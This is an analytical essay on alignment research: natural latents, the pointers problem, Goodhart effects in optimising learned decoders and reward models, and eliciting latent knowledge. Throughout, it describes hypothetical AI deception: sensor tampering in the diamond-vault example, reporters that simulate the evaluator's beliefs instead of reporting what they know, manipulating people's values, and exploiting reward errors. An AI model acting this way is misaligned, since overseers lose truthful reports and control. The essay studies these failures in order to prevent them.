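Categories are harder to handle than single objects. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) treats individual dogs as the observables and the general properties of dogs as the natural latent between them. One dog gives too little information about dogs in general, so redundancy holds better if each observable is a large random group of dogs. Each group then gives about the same summary of those general properties, and the remaining information is about particular dogs.

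*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026) describes the conditions for natural latents as stringent and the latents themselves as finicky to find. It says they are likely to make up only a subset of the concepts that people find intuitive. The post also leaves open how minds separate overlapping concepts. An orange, for example, is both a fruit and a kind of ball. The world may strongly favour one way of classifying it, or every mind may classify it differently. The natural abstraction hypothesis can deliver shared variables only if the first possibility is true, and the post says that not much is known about this.

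*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples and very rarely discussing concepts like friendship or loyalty, even though much of the alignment debate is about such concepts. It proposes test cases ranging from a particular ball and a volume of gas, through oranges and a dog named Fido, to monogamy and consciousness. The post reports no results, so we don't yet know which of them pass.

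Its commenters doubt some of the harder candidates. One points out that rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common physically except that one person can sit on them, so the concept "chair" may exist only for creatures that sit. Another suggests honesty, giving the example of an ant trap, which makes ants carry poison home as food. We wouldn't normally call whoever set it dishonest, perhaps because we don't regard ants as partners in communication, and the commenter worries that a superintelligence might see us the same way. A reply adds that words like "honesty" have approval built into their meaning. A reader of Wentworth's 2025 plan similarly objects that love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural only for minds built like ours.

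These judgements rest on intuition, and the theorem suggests how to make them more rigorous. For each concept, we would need to name the two parts of the world over which it is redundant and check that the concept accounts for what those parts share. This seems feasible for "chair", where the parts might be two large samples of furniture from different houses, but the parts are much harder to name for "honesty".

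The parts must also be things that both agents observe. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* stresses that latents belong to an environment, and that language models have mostly observed text written by people. A language model's concept of a dog therefore mostly summarises sentences about dogs, whereas a child's summarises the animals themselves. Before the theorem can connect the two concepts, someone must find observables that both agents have modelled and on which their predictions agree.

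## Value pointing: giving an AI a goal defined over human concepts

An ontological crisis involves one agent whose world model changes. Getting an AI to act on a person's values involves two world models from the start: the person's, which gives the values their meaning, and the AI's, which it uses to plan. Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), a name he took from posts by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. The variables in a person's model feel to them like pointers to real things, such as trees or other people's happiness. The problem is to specify what these variables correspond to, if anything, in the world or in another model, precisely enough that an AI could pursue it. Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

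### Values concern things we may never observe

Wentworth treats a person as an idealised agent who has a causal model of the world and chooses actions to maximise expected utility. Most of what people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, is latent in this model, so a person's utility is mostly a function of latent variables.

What people want also depends on the true values of the variables in their world models, not on their estimates of them. Wentworth's example is paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. We would care whether the names were really on it, even though we might never find out if they were left off. An AI that learns only from what people notice will miss this distinction. Suppose it asks us to rank possible worlds from pictures. We rank a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves,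 but we miss the killings in worlds where no reporter found the graves, so the AI may conclude that we want genocides to stay out of the news.

Watching what people do wouldn't reveal everything they care about either. Suppose a person's utility is a sum of terms, Σᵢ fᵢ(Xᵢ), one for each thing they care about. To make a decision that affects only X₃, they need to compare only the values of f₃(X₃), so their choice reveals nothing about the other terms. For example, someone can care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their actions will ever affect, and their choices wouldn't show it.

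Some latent variables also refer to nothing real. A person may value the happiness of ghosts, and want the ghosts to *be* happy rather than merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person. Trees are a much easier case. Wentworth expects even an alien with a very different model to notice the repeating pattern in trees, because examining one tree tells you about others.

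### The dilemma

Wentworth describes a dilemma over which model an AI should use to plan. The person's own model contains all the inputs to the utility function, but it may predict badly and be unable to represent some of the AI's options. People who lived before modern science, for example, couldn't have ranked a plan that involved genetic engineering. The AI's own model is better, but it may lack the variables that the utility function needs.

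A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* proposed a compromise between them. The designers fix a loose model in human terms, which specifies what kinds of states there are but leaves much of their behaviour open. The AI may then consider only hypotheses that come with a map from their states to the states of the loose model. Because every hypothesis includes this map, the goal is always defined. The reviewer expects a loose enough model to accommodate many possible worlds. But the AI can't consider a world that no such map fits, which is a milder form of AIXI-atomic's problem.

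Demski separated this mismatch from several related problems in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). Even a perfect copy of a person's judgement would only find options that look good to that person, so we also need to define what it would mean to apply their values better than they can. Nobody can write down all human values, so we need a compact instruction that makes an AI learn them. The evidence may also fit several sets of values equally well. And an AI that is unsure what people value has an incentive to change their values to ones that are easier to satisfy.

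Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. Many psychologists think depression is a set of phenomena that reinforce each other, although people talk about it as if it were one hidden condition that causes the symptoms. An AI might model in detail how these phenomena affect each other and have no variable for depression. It should be better placed than we are to help, but we would be asking it to reduce something its model doesn't contain.

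He also thinks the ghost example needs revising, because if there are no ghosts, nobody has to worry about whether ghosts are happy. In his version, people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives by the wishes of their ancestors' ghosts. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts might keep these values without the justification, abandon them all, or reconsider them one by one. An AI might correctly predict which they would do, but the person might not trust their own first reaction. A commenter replied that most people's values don't depend on any one such variable, so losing it would change little. That seems right for ghosts, but much less so for variables like "person" or "happiness".

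To resolve the dilemma, some proposals use a concept the AI already has as its goal, others use the AI's model of what people want, and others use the output of a learned translator.

### Attaching value to a concept the AI already has

Steven Byrnes describes the most direct method in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023). The plan is for a future AI that learns by model-based reinforcement learning, roughly as he thinks the brain does. One part of the AI models the world, and another, the value function, rates each thought or plan as attractive or unattractive. Rewards normally train these ratings. Byrnes would wait until the AI had learned the concept "human flourishing" from human language, find the neural activations that go with it, and edit the value function to rate those activations extremely highly.

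He compares the AI to a person whose greatest hero says the moon is wonderful. The person begins to like moon posters and the idea of going to the moon, and would strongly oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. In his simplified model, a complex thought's rating is a weighted average of its parts' ratings, so anything involving the moon becomes more attractive. Plans involving human flourishing would become more attractive to the AI in the same way.

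This method needs a shared variable. System B, the two-bit system that stores M and N where C = M xor N, has no slot for C that could receive a high rating. Ratings summed over its slots can't favour both states with C = 1 over both states with C = 0, for the same reason a linear probe fails on B. Byrnes similarly thinks the target has to be a single chunk in the AI's model. He rejects a commenter's suggestion, the total subjective utility of all sentient beings weighted by their consciousness, because it is a thought with many steps rather than one concept.

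Someone also has to find the right chunk. Byrnes suggests letting the AI watch videos and recording which activations occur when a character says "human flourishing". Those activations might represent a person saying the words rather than flourishing itself, so he would check when else they occur and what they connect to. A concept like "I am being helpful" is harder to find, because people would have to identify times when the AI is sincerely helpful, and its behaviour doesn't show whether it is sincere.

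If the edit selects the right concept, the AI has no reason to deceive itself. It would use its current value function to rate a plan to make itself believe that people are flourishing, and the plan would rate poorly because it wouldn't make people flourish. This is an advantage over rewarding an agent for pictures of diamonds, which the agent could fake.

Byrnes is more pessimistic in the later *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), where he describes a concept as a fuzzy bundle of associations that shift as the AI learns. When people ask whether some strange new situation counts as human flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions, so they think the concept extends well to new cases. The AI's concept has no connection to those reactions. It might match ours in every situation so far and then differ in a new one, where the AI would give the high rating to whatever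 fits its own concept.

A commenter on that post disagreed, arguing that models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they got from human text and later training, and that much of human morality is itself learned from culture. Byrnes had already responded to a similar point in a footnote, where he argued that internet text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a language model that handles such cases well isn't extrapolating very far. He is concerned with larger changes, more like the one from ancient Egypt to today. It is hard to see how anyone could test a model on changes of that size in advance.

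### Deferring to the AI's model of what people want

An AI that predicts people well has to model what they believe and want. This model contains human variables even if the AI uses them for nothing else. It might predict how a person's beliefs about ghosts affect their behaviour without treating ghosts as real. An AI could therefore take as its goal whatever people want according to its model, judging each outcome by what they would believe about it.

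However, the variables in this model follow people's beliefs, and not the AI's best evidence. Suppose H is a person's belief about C. While the person is well informed, H and C agree. If the AI learns that C is 0 while the person still believes that it is 1, a goal defined by H counts as achieved. The AI can also raise H by changing the person's mind, and this may be easier than changing C. In Demski's example, it convinces people that it has cured depression. (The same substitution, in an AI that answers questions, is the "human simulator" discussed under eliciting latent knowledge.)

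Demski's remedy is for the AI to defer to people about which models to trust, instead of about the outcome. He imagines a psychiatrist whose Nobel-winning theory of depression has led to better treatments. Most of us would trust this person's judgement of how depressed someone is over our own, even if we didn't understand the theory. An AI could likewise pursue our values using the models that we believe track the things we care about. We would have to believe that the AI's estimate is robustly correlated with the true value. Correlation with *our* estimate would be the wrong target, since the AI could achieve it by fooling us.

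This seems like the right thing to ask for, and it doesn't require the AI to have a variable for depression. But we come to trust a psychiatrist partly by seeing patients recover. With an AI, we would need comparable evidence in cases where we can't check the outcome ourselves.

It is also hard to say what people want. Inferring a person's values from their behaviour requires separating those values from the person's irrationality, and Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong showing that even some simple explanations of the behaviour have the values exactly reversed. People's goals also change under influence. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that these goals are under-determined, and that it is very hard to draw a principled line between counselling someone and manipulating them. Demski discusses a partial fix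 in which the AI helps people only as they are at this moment, so that it gains nothing by altering their later wishes, but its goal then changes whenever they do.

### Optimising what a translator reports

A learned translator requires less of the AI's internals, because the concept only has to be recoverable from them. People label some situations, train a decoder to predict the labels from the AI's state, and let the AI search for plans whose predicted results the decoder scores highly. For example, system B could pursue C = 1 by using the formula M + N − 2MN as its score. Natural latents, the bridge proposed in the previous section, would help by guaranteeing that the AI's state determines the concept.

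A learned decoder makes errors, and a search for high scores selects for them. Let V be the true value of a plan and X the decoder's error, so that the decoded score is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent standard normal variables (bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the AI picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans.

We first need the winner's score. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables:

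E[max] ≈ (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴

For n = 1,000 this is 3.24. The score U has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, and the winner's expected score is 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58.

Next we divide the score into value and error. V and X have the same distribution, so knowing only their sum gives us no reason to expect one to be larger than the other:

E[V | U = u] = E[X | U = u] = u/2

The winner is therefore worth about 2.29 on average, but the decoder scores it at about 4.58, twice its true value. For a randomly chosen plan, the decoder's average error is zero. With a perfect decoder, the AI would have found a plan worth 3.24, so the errors reduce the value it achieves by 29 per cent.

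If the error has standard deviation σ instead of 1, the winner is worth 3.24/√(1 + σ²) on average. This is 2.90 for σ = 0.5 but only 1.45 for σ = 2, even though the winning score at σ = 2 is about 7.2.

People who know about this effect can halve every score to estimate the winner's value correctly, but this doesn't change the ranking, so the AI still picks the same plan. To choose better, the AI would need information about which plans the decoder is likely to score incorrectly.

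### When searching harder makes things worse

In the normal case, a larger search still helps, because it increases the true value as well as the error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains that this depends on the shape of the error distribution. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Very large values of a normal variable are extremely rare, so a high sum most often comes from a moderately high value plus a moderately high error. With a heavy-tailed error, where extreme values are much less rare, a very high sum usually comes from one enormous error and an ordinary value.

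To see how large the difference can be, keep V standard normal and let X follow Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. Typical errors are hardly larger than before. Half of them are smaller than 0.82 in size, compared with 0.67 for the normal distribution. But the chance of an error above x now falls only as about 1/(2x²). Numerical integration gives these expected true values for the winning plan:

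| Plans considered | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.12 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the best of 1,000 plans is barely better than a random one, even though its decoded score is typically around 27.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for error that is independent of the value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected value of plans that score above a threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without bound.

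They also examine a common safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models. This method scores a model's answers with a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate them. The reward model plays the same role as our decoder, though it reads text instead of an internal state. To keep the trained model close to the original, developers usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. This penalty may not help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The trained model can produce answers with error above some huge t only about c/t of the time, for a constant c, and still raise the average reward by about c. Because such answers weren't very rare in the original model, the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

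The reward models the researchers tested look safer than this. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed rewards to text from a Llama chat model. The researchers also searched for token sequences that get unusually high rewards. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, a very small gain for a divergence of 13.35 nats (about 19 bits). But they warn that the rewards used in future systems could have heavy-tailed errors.

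Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate it. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post thought the assumption made the model too simple for most applications. In some situations, a proxy can stop tracking the value altogether, and a search may lead to those situations because they score highly. For example, a smile on a human-looking face usually indicates a happy person, but it indicates nothing in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people.

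Even without heavy tails, errors can do damage if their size depends on a plan's value. Suppose the decoder is exact except for plans with a value between −1 and 1, where it makes normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Its average error is zero at every level of value. Yet the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is almost always one of these mediocre plans, worth less than 1, when a plan worth 3.24 was available.

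Someone who only reads the decoder doesn't create this pressure. A monitor that decodes whether the diamond is still in the vault is applied to whatever situations arise, and nothing selects them for their high scores. With standard normal errors, the decoder overstates the value by 2.29 or more in only about 1 per cent of these readings, while 2.29 is the average overstatement for the winner of the search. But the pressure returns if people use the readings to choose between options. For example, a company that trains 1,000 versions of a system and deploys the one its monitor rates safest is carrying out the same search.

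### Whether rough concepts are good enough

One reply is that an AI can optimise less hard. Even with heavy-tailed errors, picking the best of ten plans gives 0.70, much better than picking at random. Byrnes likewise aims only for a future much better than the present, and says he has no plan for reaching an optimal one. This is a reasonable defence of weak searches, but the designers have to know where to stop, which depends on errors they have rarely or never seen. In the heavy-tailed example, about one plan in 200 has an error above 10. A test on 50 randomly chosen plans would include no such plan 78 per cent of the time.

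The other reply relies on convergence. If AIs come to use approximately our concepts, people only have to indicate which of an AI's concepts they mean by "flourishing", rather than teach it the concept. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, so 20 yes-or-no labels would be enough if each one ruled out half of the remaining candidates. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* notes that natural selection couldn't point human motivation at inclusive genetic fitness, because until recently people had no such concept. AIs will plausibly have concepts like honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. The essay grants that an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

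The 20-bit figure depends on labels being able to distinguish the intended concept from similar ones. Byrnes doubts that they can for concepts like "don't be misleading". An AI could instead learn "don't get caught being misleading", which also requires a model of what the other person believes. He expects the AI to learn the second concept first, because people get annoyed when they notice they've been misled. Labels from people who haven't noticed they were misled will fit "don't get caught being misleading" better than the intended concept.

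Wentworth's earlier *Alignment by Default* (2020) sketches a more hopeful scenario, in which human values are simpler to represent than the details of how people collected the data, so adding some noise would push the AI towards the values. Byrnes sees no reason to expect the concept we want to always be the simpler one. He also thinks convergence on today's concepts wouldn't be enough, because an AI deciding whether a new technology is good has to judge the world as it would be once people use it, and that world may have different natural abstractions from ours.

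## Eliciting latent knowledge: getting an AI to report what it knows

People could ask an AI factual questions about what its plans would lead to and decide for themselves which outcomes they want, instead of giving it a human goal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this idea into a research problem, known as ELK. The concern is that an AI could predict the future well because it has inferred facts that no camera shows, while people have no reliable way to get it to report those facts.

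### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The example is a vault with a diamond in it and an AI that controls the vault's sensors and machinery. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the camera's recording so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera will show next. People rate these predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose video they will rate highly.

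Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake gets the same rating as one that stops a thief. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

The predictor's internal state should contain the information people lack. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, something in its computation must reflect what happened to the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output of the same network, which reads the predictor's state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. For example, they could let a weak AI run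 the vault, because its attempts at tampering would be obvious on video. They would have to hope that the reporter still answers correctly when the tampering is invisible.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

To see how this could fail, they consider a simple case in which people and the predictor both reason with Bayesian networks, but with different variables. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables with arrows into it.

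One possible reporter is the *direct translator*, which works out the human variables from the predictor's variables. Suppose people have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which human value covers that point.

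Another possible reporter is the *human simulator*. It uses only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor's state, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

We can state the difference exactly. Let S be the set of histories of the world that a person can conceive of, let P be the person's prior probabilities over them, and let O(s) be the record that history s would produce, meaning the actions and the video. The predictor has its own set of histories S′ and its own function O′, but the records are of the same kind. Suppose there is a correct translation c from S′ to S. When the predictor has inferred the history s′, the direct translator answers from c(s′), and the human simulator answers from

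c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The right-hand side depends on s′ only through the record O′(s′), so the human simulator can't distinguish histories that produce the same record. For example, c\* gives the same beliefs for a history in which the diamond stays in the vault and one in which a thief takes it and leaves a looping video, whereas the translation c distinguishes them.

In the training cases, a person can tell what happened from the record, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, since the problem remains even with perfect labels.

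### What the aim requires

The predictor doesn't need a variable for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues allow that it might represent the world as atoms or vibrating strings where people see solid objects. They also imagine a predictor that forecasts society using principles that don't involve what any individual wants. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which people wouldn't recognise the predictor's variables as abstractions.

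The reporter only needs to give correct answers to questions that would be unambiguous to someone who understood what had happened. Suppose the predictor describes the world as constantly changing fields, and we ask whether this is the chair we sat on a minute ago. If it is, the reporter should say yes, even though the predictor doesn't represent any object that persists from one minute to the next. If somebody has replaced the chair with a lookalike, the reporter should not say that the chair has been standing there the whole time.

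In a harder example, people blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, while the predictor models viruses. If ten guests catch influenza at a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the reporter should answer that there was no miasma. They add that a concept this vague could never give a clear case of failure.

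ELK therefore needs human concepts to be recoverable, but not shared variables. The whole training procedure may use only about as much computation as training the predictor by itself, so the presence of the information isn't enough if finding a translator takes too much computation. The predictor should also have used the fact in question. One of ELK's signs of knowledge is a feature of the computation that correlates robustly with the fact and improves the predictions because of that correlation. This excludes facts that the state determines but the predictor doesn't use, such as whether a number in a language model's prompt is prime. The feature can be spread over the whole state, and nobody has to be able to set it separately. System B, which stores M and N, would qualify if its predictions depended on M xor N.

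The reporter only reads the AI's internal state, but the AI searches for plans that people will approve after hearing the reporter's answers. The search can therefore favor plans that the reporter describes wrongly, just as it can favor plans that score well because of errors in a decoded goal.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can find a plausible predictor for which it could produce the wrong reporter. Their counterexamples therefore show what could go wrong, but not how often it would.

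The first proposal is to label harder cases. A person could operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that would fool an observer, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates the observer would get these cases wrong. But a better simulator could check for every trick a person might have used, and so match the operator's labels. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows. AI assistants could perhaps teach people that physics, but this might take far more computation than training the predictor.

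Another idea, imitative generalisation, is to find the change to people's own Bayesian network that most improves its predictions, then have them label cases with the improved network. This works only if variables such as "diamond" and "robber" keep their meanings after the change. The best network might have neither variable, in which case people who adopted it could predict the video but couldn't say where the diamond was, which is the ontological crisis again. So imitative generalisation needs shared variables for people to label anything beyond the video.

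### Penalties on the reporter

The other strategies penalise features of the reporter that human simulators are likely to have. Christiano and colleagues write that using information beyond the reporter's behaviour "seems necessary", because many reporters fit the training answers and some will behave badly elsewhere. We can check whether each penalty assumes that the predictor's variables overlap with ours, or that the predictor works out events in the same causal order as we would. If most do, ELK will in practice need much more than recoverable information.

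**Complexity.** A human simulator has to contain everything people know about the world, while a direct translator only has to specify how each human concept relates to the predictor's variables. The translator may therefore be simpler, in which case a complexity penalty would favour it. If the predictor has a variable for the diamond's location, the translator needs only that variable's address. For system B it needs two addresses and an xor, which is hardly longer. But the translator can grow without any obvious limit as the predictor's variables differ more from ours, while the human simulator stays the same size.

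They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they talk about objects that drift or flicker. The translator has to store the pattern of cells for each object, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern, while the rules people use to predict the objects grow more slowly. For an object of a million cells, the pattern could take about a million bits, but the rule "it moves diagonally" would be no longer than for a small object. The penalty would then favour the human simulator. So this strategy needs a short translation, but not a shared variable or a shared causal order.

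**Penalizing computation time** could favor a direct translator over a human simulator. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning about the whole video, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. This strategy needs the translation to be fast, but again doesn't need a shared variable. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, though, the translator may need a great many of them for a single answer, whereas the simulator's work depends only on the human network and the difficulty of the training cases. People could increase that work by adding cases that require harder inferences, but the hardest ones, such as decrypting a message, might defeat both reporters. Christiano and colleagues find this strategy more hopeful than the complexity penalty because they can't rule out a dataset that gives the translator a lasting advantage.

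**Dependence on downstream variables.** The predictor computes the video last, so people could penalise a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it needs before answering. Suppose a robber puts a picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has predicted the theft, but the human simulator needs the rest of the video, because the picture might tear later and reveal the robber.

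This strategy assumes a shared causal order. If the predictor computed the whole history at once, or worked backwards from the last frame, it might not compute the theft before the video. The strategy can also fail when the order is the same. For example, a robber might first fix the camera so that it will always show a diamond, then steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once he has fixed the camera, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so, and the penalty rewards this shortcut.

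Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters that work with many predictors, in order to count against the human simulator. The human simulator reads only the record, so it would give sensible answers with any predictor that represents records in the same way. The direct translator depends on details of the predictor, such as whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, so a small change to the predictor may turn its answers into gibberish.

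This penalty doesn't need shared variables. A translator, together with what people know about the world, should reveal a lot about the predictor, provided that the relations between human concepts hold, at least roughly, between their translations. The strategy fails when the predictor is large but easy to describe, such as a huge number of atoms that obey a few laws. A human simulator could then include a short description of its own predictor and produce nonsense when attached to any other predictor.

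People could also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many inputs. In one example, a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and a harmless-looking action X tends to corrupt the camera. When X occurs, the predictor assigns a 49 per cent probability to the camera being corrupted and, independently, a 1 per cent probability to the vault stopping the thief. People don't understand what X does, so they give each event a probability of 1 per cent. The diamond looks safe on video if either event happens.

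By the predictor's reckoning, the diamond looks safe in 49.5 per cent of these cases. A person who sees it there has two equally good explanations and gives each a probability of about one half. Averaged over all the cases with X, the two reporters give these probabilities:

| | Tampering | Successful defence | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
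| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.2% |

(The original gives 0.5 per cent for the simulator's "both", which is the figure for only those cases where the diamond looks safe.)

The human simulator almost never reports both tampering and defence, because either one is enough to explain the video. People could penalise this pattern as suspicious, but they have to be right that the two events are independent. The check uses only answers in human terms, so it requires no assumptions about the predictor's variables or the order of its computation.

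A reporter could learn to fake the right correlations, but it would first need information about where people's predictions go wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it could learn this from a model only twice the size of the human network. If the predictor is 10¹² times as large as the human network, faking the correlations could still take much less computation than translating.

Of these strategies, only imitative generalisation requires shared variables, and only the downstream penalty requires a shared causal order, but most need some common structure. The penalties on complexity and time, for example, become less reliable as the translation between the predictor's variables and ours gets longer. ELK allows a predictor to use any variables, but these methods are most likely to work when its variables are close to ours.

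### Interpretations that a reporter can make up

A reporter can also be wrong without simulating anybody. It can interpret the predictor's state in a way that makes all the answers it was taught true but doesn't track the diamond in other cases. Christiano and colleagues warn that when a human concept is a very complicated function of the state, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that people are looking for.

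Suppose the predictor's state is different in each of 1,000 situations, and people have labelled 900 of them yes or no. If the reporter can compute any function of the state, it can match all 900 labels and give either answer in each of the other 100. So 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible reporters fit the labels, but only one is right in all 1,000 situations.

Consistency rules don't necessarily help. Suppose people also ask whether anybody took the diamond, and require that it be gone exactly when somebody took it. The reporter can still choose between "taken and gone" and "not taken and there" for each unlabelled situation, so 2¹⁰⁰ consistent sets of answers remain. Christiano and colleagues believe de Blanc's map between world models, which also relies on consistency, is open to counterexamples like theirs.

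The remedy for made-up interpretations in interchange interventions was to allow only simple translators. In ELK, that restriction might also exclude the direct translator, because the correct translation is complicated for some of the predictors the problem covers. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the correct translation is more complex than the predictor itself.

### An impossibility theorem

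*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines ELK formally and proves a limit on what feedback about answers can achieve. It uses causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show which variables affect which. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for what training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses.

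The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, together with a question Q, and gives an answer D. The amount of sunshine, Y, influences the measurements, but nobody measures it directly. The developers can therefore check an answer about temperature against the measurements, but they can't make the reward depend directly on Y.

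A change in circumstances, such as reports from a hotter country, is an intervention on the diagram. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from each possible intervention to a policy. An agent is *robustly capable* if each of these policies maximizes expected reward.

They also distinguish truthfulness from honesty. The answer y to a question about Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the agent's own model, given what the agent observes:

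Pr_agent(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_agent(Y = y′ | observations) for every value y′

An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee makes a wrong call by relying on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. But if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answer is also the true one. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem a good way to train an honest agent.

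Somebody has to judge which answers are true, however. Let E be the evaluator's best guess about Y, and let the training reward the agent when D = E. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. (The proof requires some technical conditions on the environment.)

The main theorem assumes a better evaluator, who is never wrong during training but would be wrong in some circumstances outside it. It applies to training strategies that are *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could produce any agent that performs optimally in the training circumstances. Under the theorem, such a strategy may produce an "evaluation simulator", which reports what the evaluator would believe. This is the human simulator, except that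 the evaluator need not be human.

The proof compares two rewards: U, for giving the most probable value of Y, and Ũ, for matching E. During training, the evaluator is always right, so the same policies are optimal for both rewards. If an agent's policies are optimal for Ũ in all circumstances, they are also optimal for U in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce that agent. But when the evaluator is wrong, the agent gives the evaluator's answer, even though its own model assigns a higher probability to another.

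Suppose the evaluator infers sunshine from the temperature, which works for every report in training. Then somebody puts a heater next to the thermometer. An evaluation simulator that has information about the heater may infer that the day was overcast and still answer that it was sunny.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. If training doesn't favour honest agents, it may produce a dishonest one, though the theorem doesn't give the probability of this. The paper's abstract states somewhat more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But gradient descent may favour some agents over others even when the feedback doesn't distinguish them, and it might happen to favour honest ones. Developers who relied on this would need some reason to think it does.

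### The variables are given

In this framework, a question is the name of a variable in the true causal model. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model has exactly the same variables and that the questions refer to them unambiguously, which they acknowledge sets ontology mismatch aside. The developers therefore start with the shared variables and common language that ontology identification has to look for. The theorem still holds, so even an AI with exactly our variables could learn from feedback to report what people would believe.

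This definition of honesty fails if the agent's model has no variable Y, because Pr_agent(Y = y) then has no value. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would mean in that case. We could define it as the answer that is most probable after we apply the translation c to the agent's beliefs. Honesty would then need shared information rather than shared variables, but it would also need a correct translation to exist. It seems reasonable to assume that one exists for diamonds, but doubtful for miasma.

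Two of the paper's co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, had earlier proved that robust agents learn causal models. As Friedl and colleagues restate the theorem, an agent that performs close enough to optimally under all shifts in its environment must have a model close to the true causal model. This holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the circumstances and the agent's decision affects only its reward. The theorem may seem to show that capable agents converge on the right variables.

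This result also takes the variables as given. The shifts change variables in a particular diagram, and the theorem concerns the agent's probabilities for those same variables. Because the theorem treats an agent as a map from shifts to policies, it doesn't specify how the agent stores its model. Systems A and B could respond the same way to every shift in C and N, and both would then count as having learned the causal model, even though only A has a slot for C.

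### What access to the internals adds

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training but compute them differently, and people who can inspect the computation can use this difference to tell them apart. The human simulator's answer depends on the predictor's state only through the record. People could collect pairs of states with the same record but different inferred histories. If a reporter never gives different answers within a pair, even when the states differ in many ways, it is probably a human simulator. This test needs no labels for the new cases. However, a reporter with a made-up interpretation can pass if its answers depend on some irrelevant part of the state.

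Christiano and colleagues note that if the predictor has a shared variable for the diamond, so that a single neuron encodes the answer, people can look through the neurons by hand or penalise reporters that read many of them. They might still pick a neuron for "a person thinks the diamond is there" by mistake, but choosing between two neurons is much easier than choosing among 2¹⁰⁰ functions. How each relates to other neurons could help to distinguish them. For example, the neuron for the diamond might help to produce the predicted video, while the neuron for the person's belief might depend on that video.

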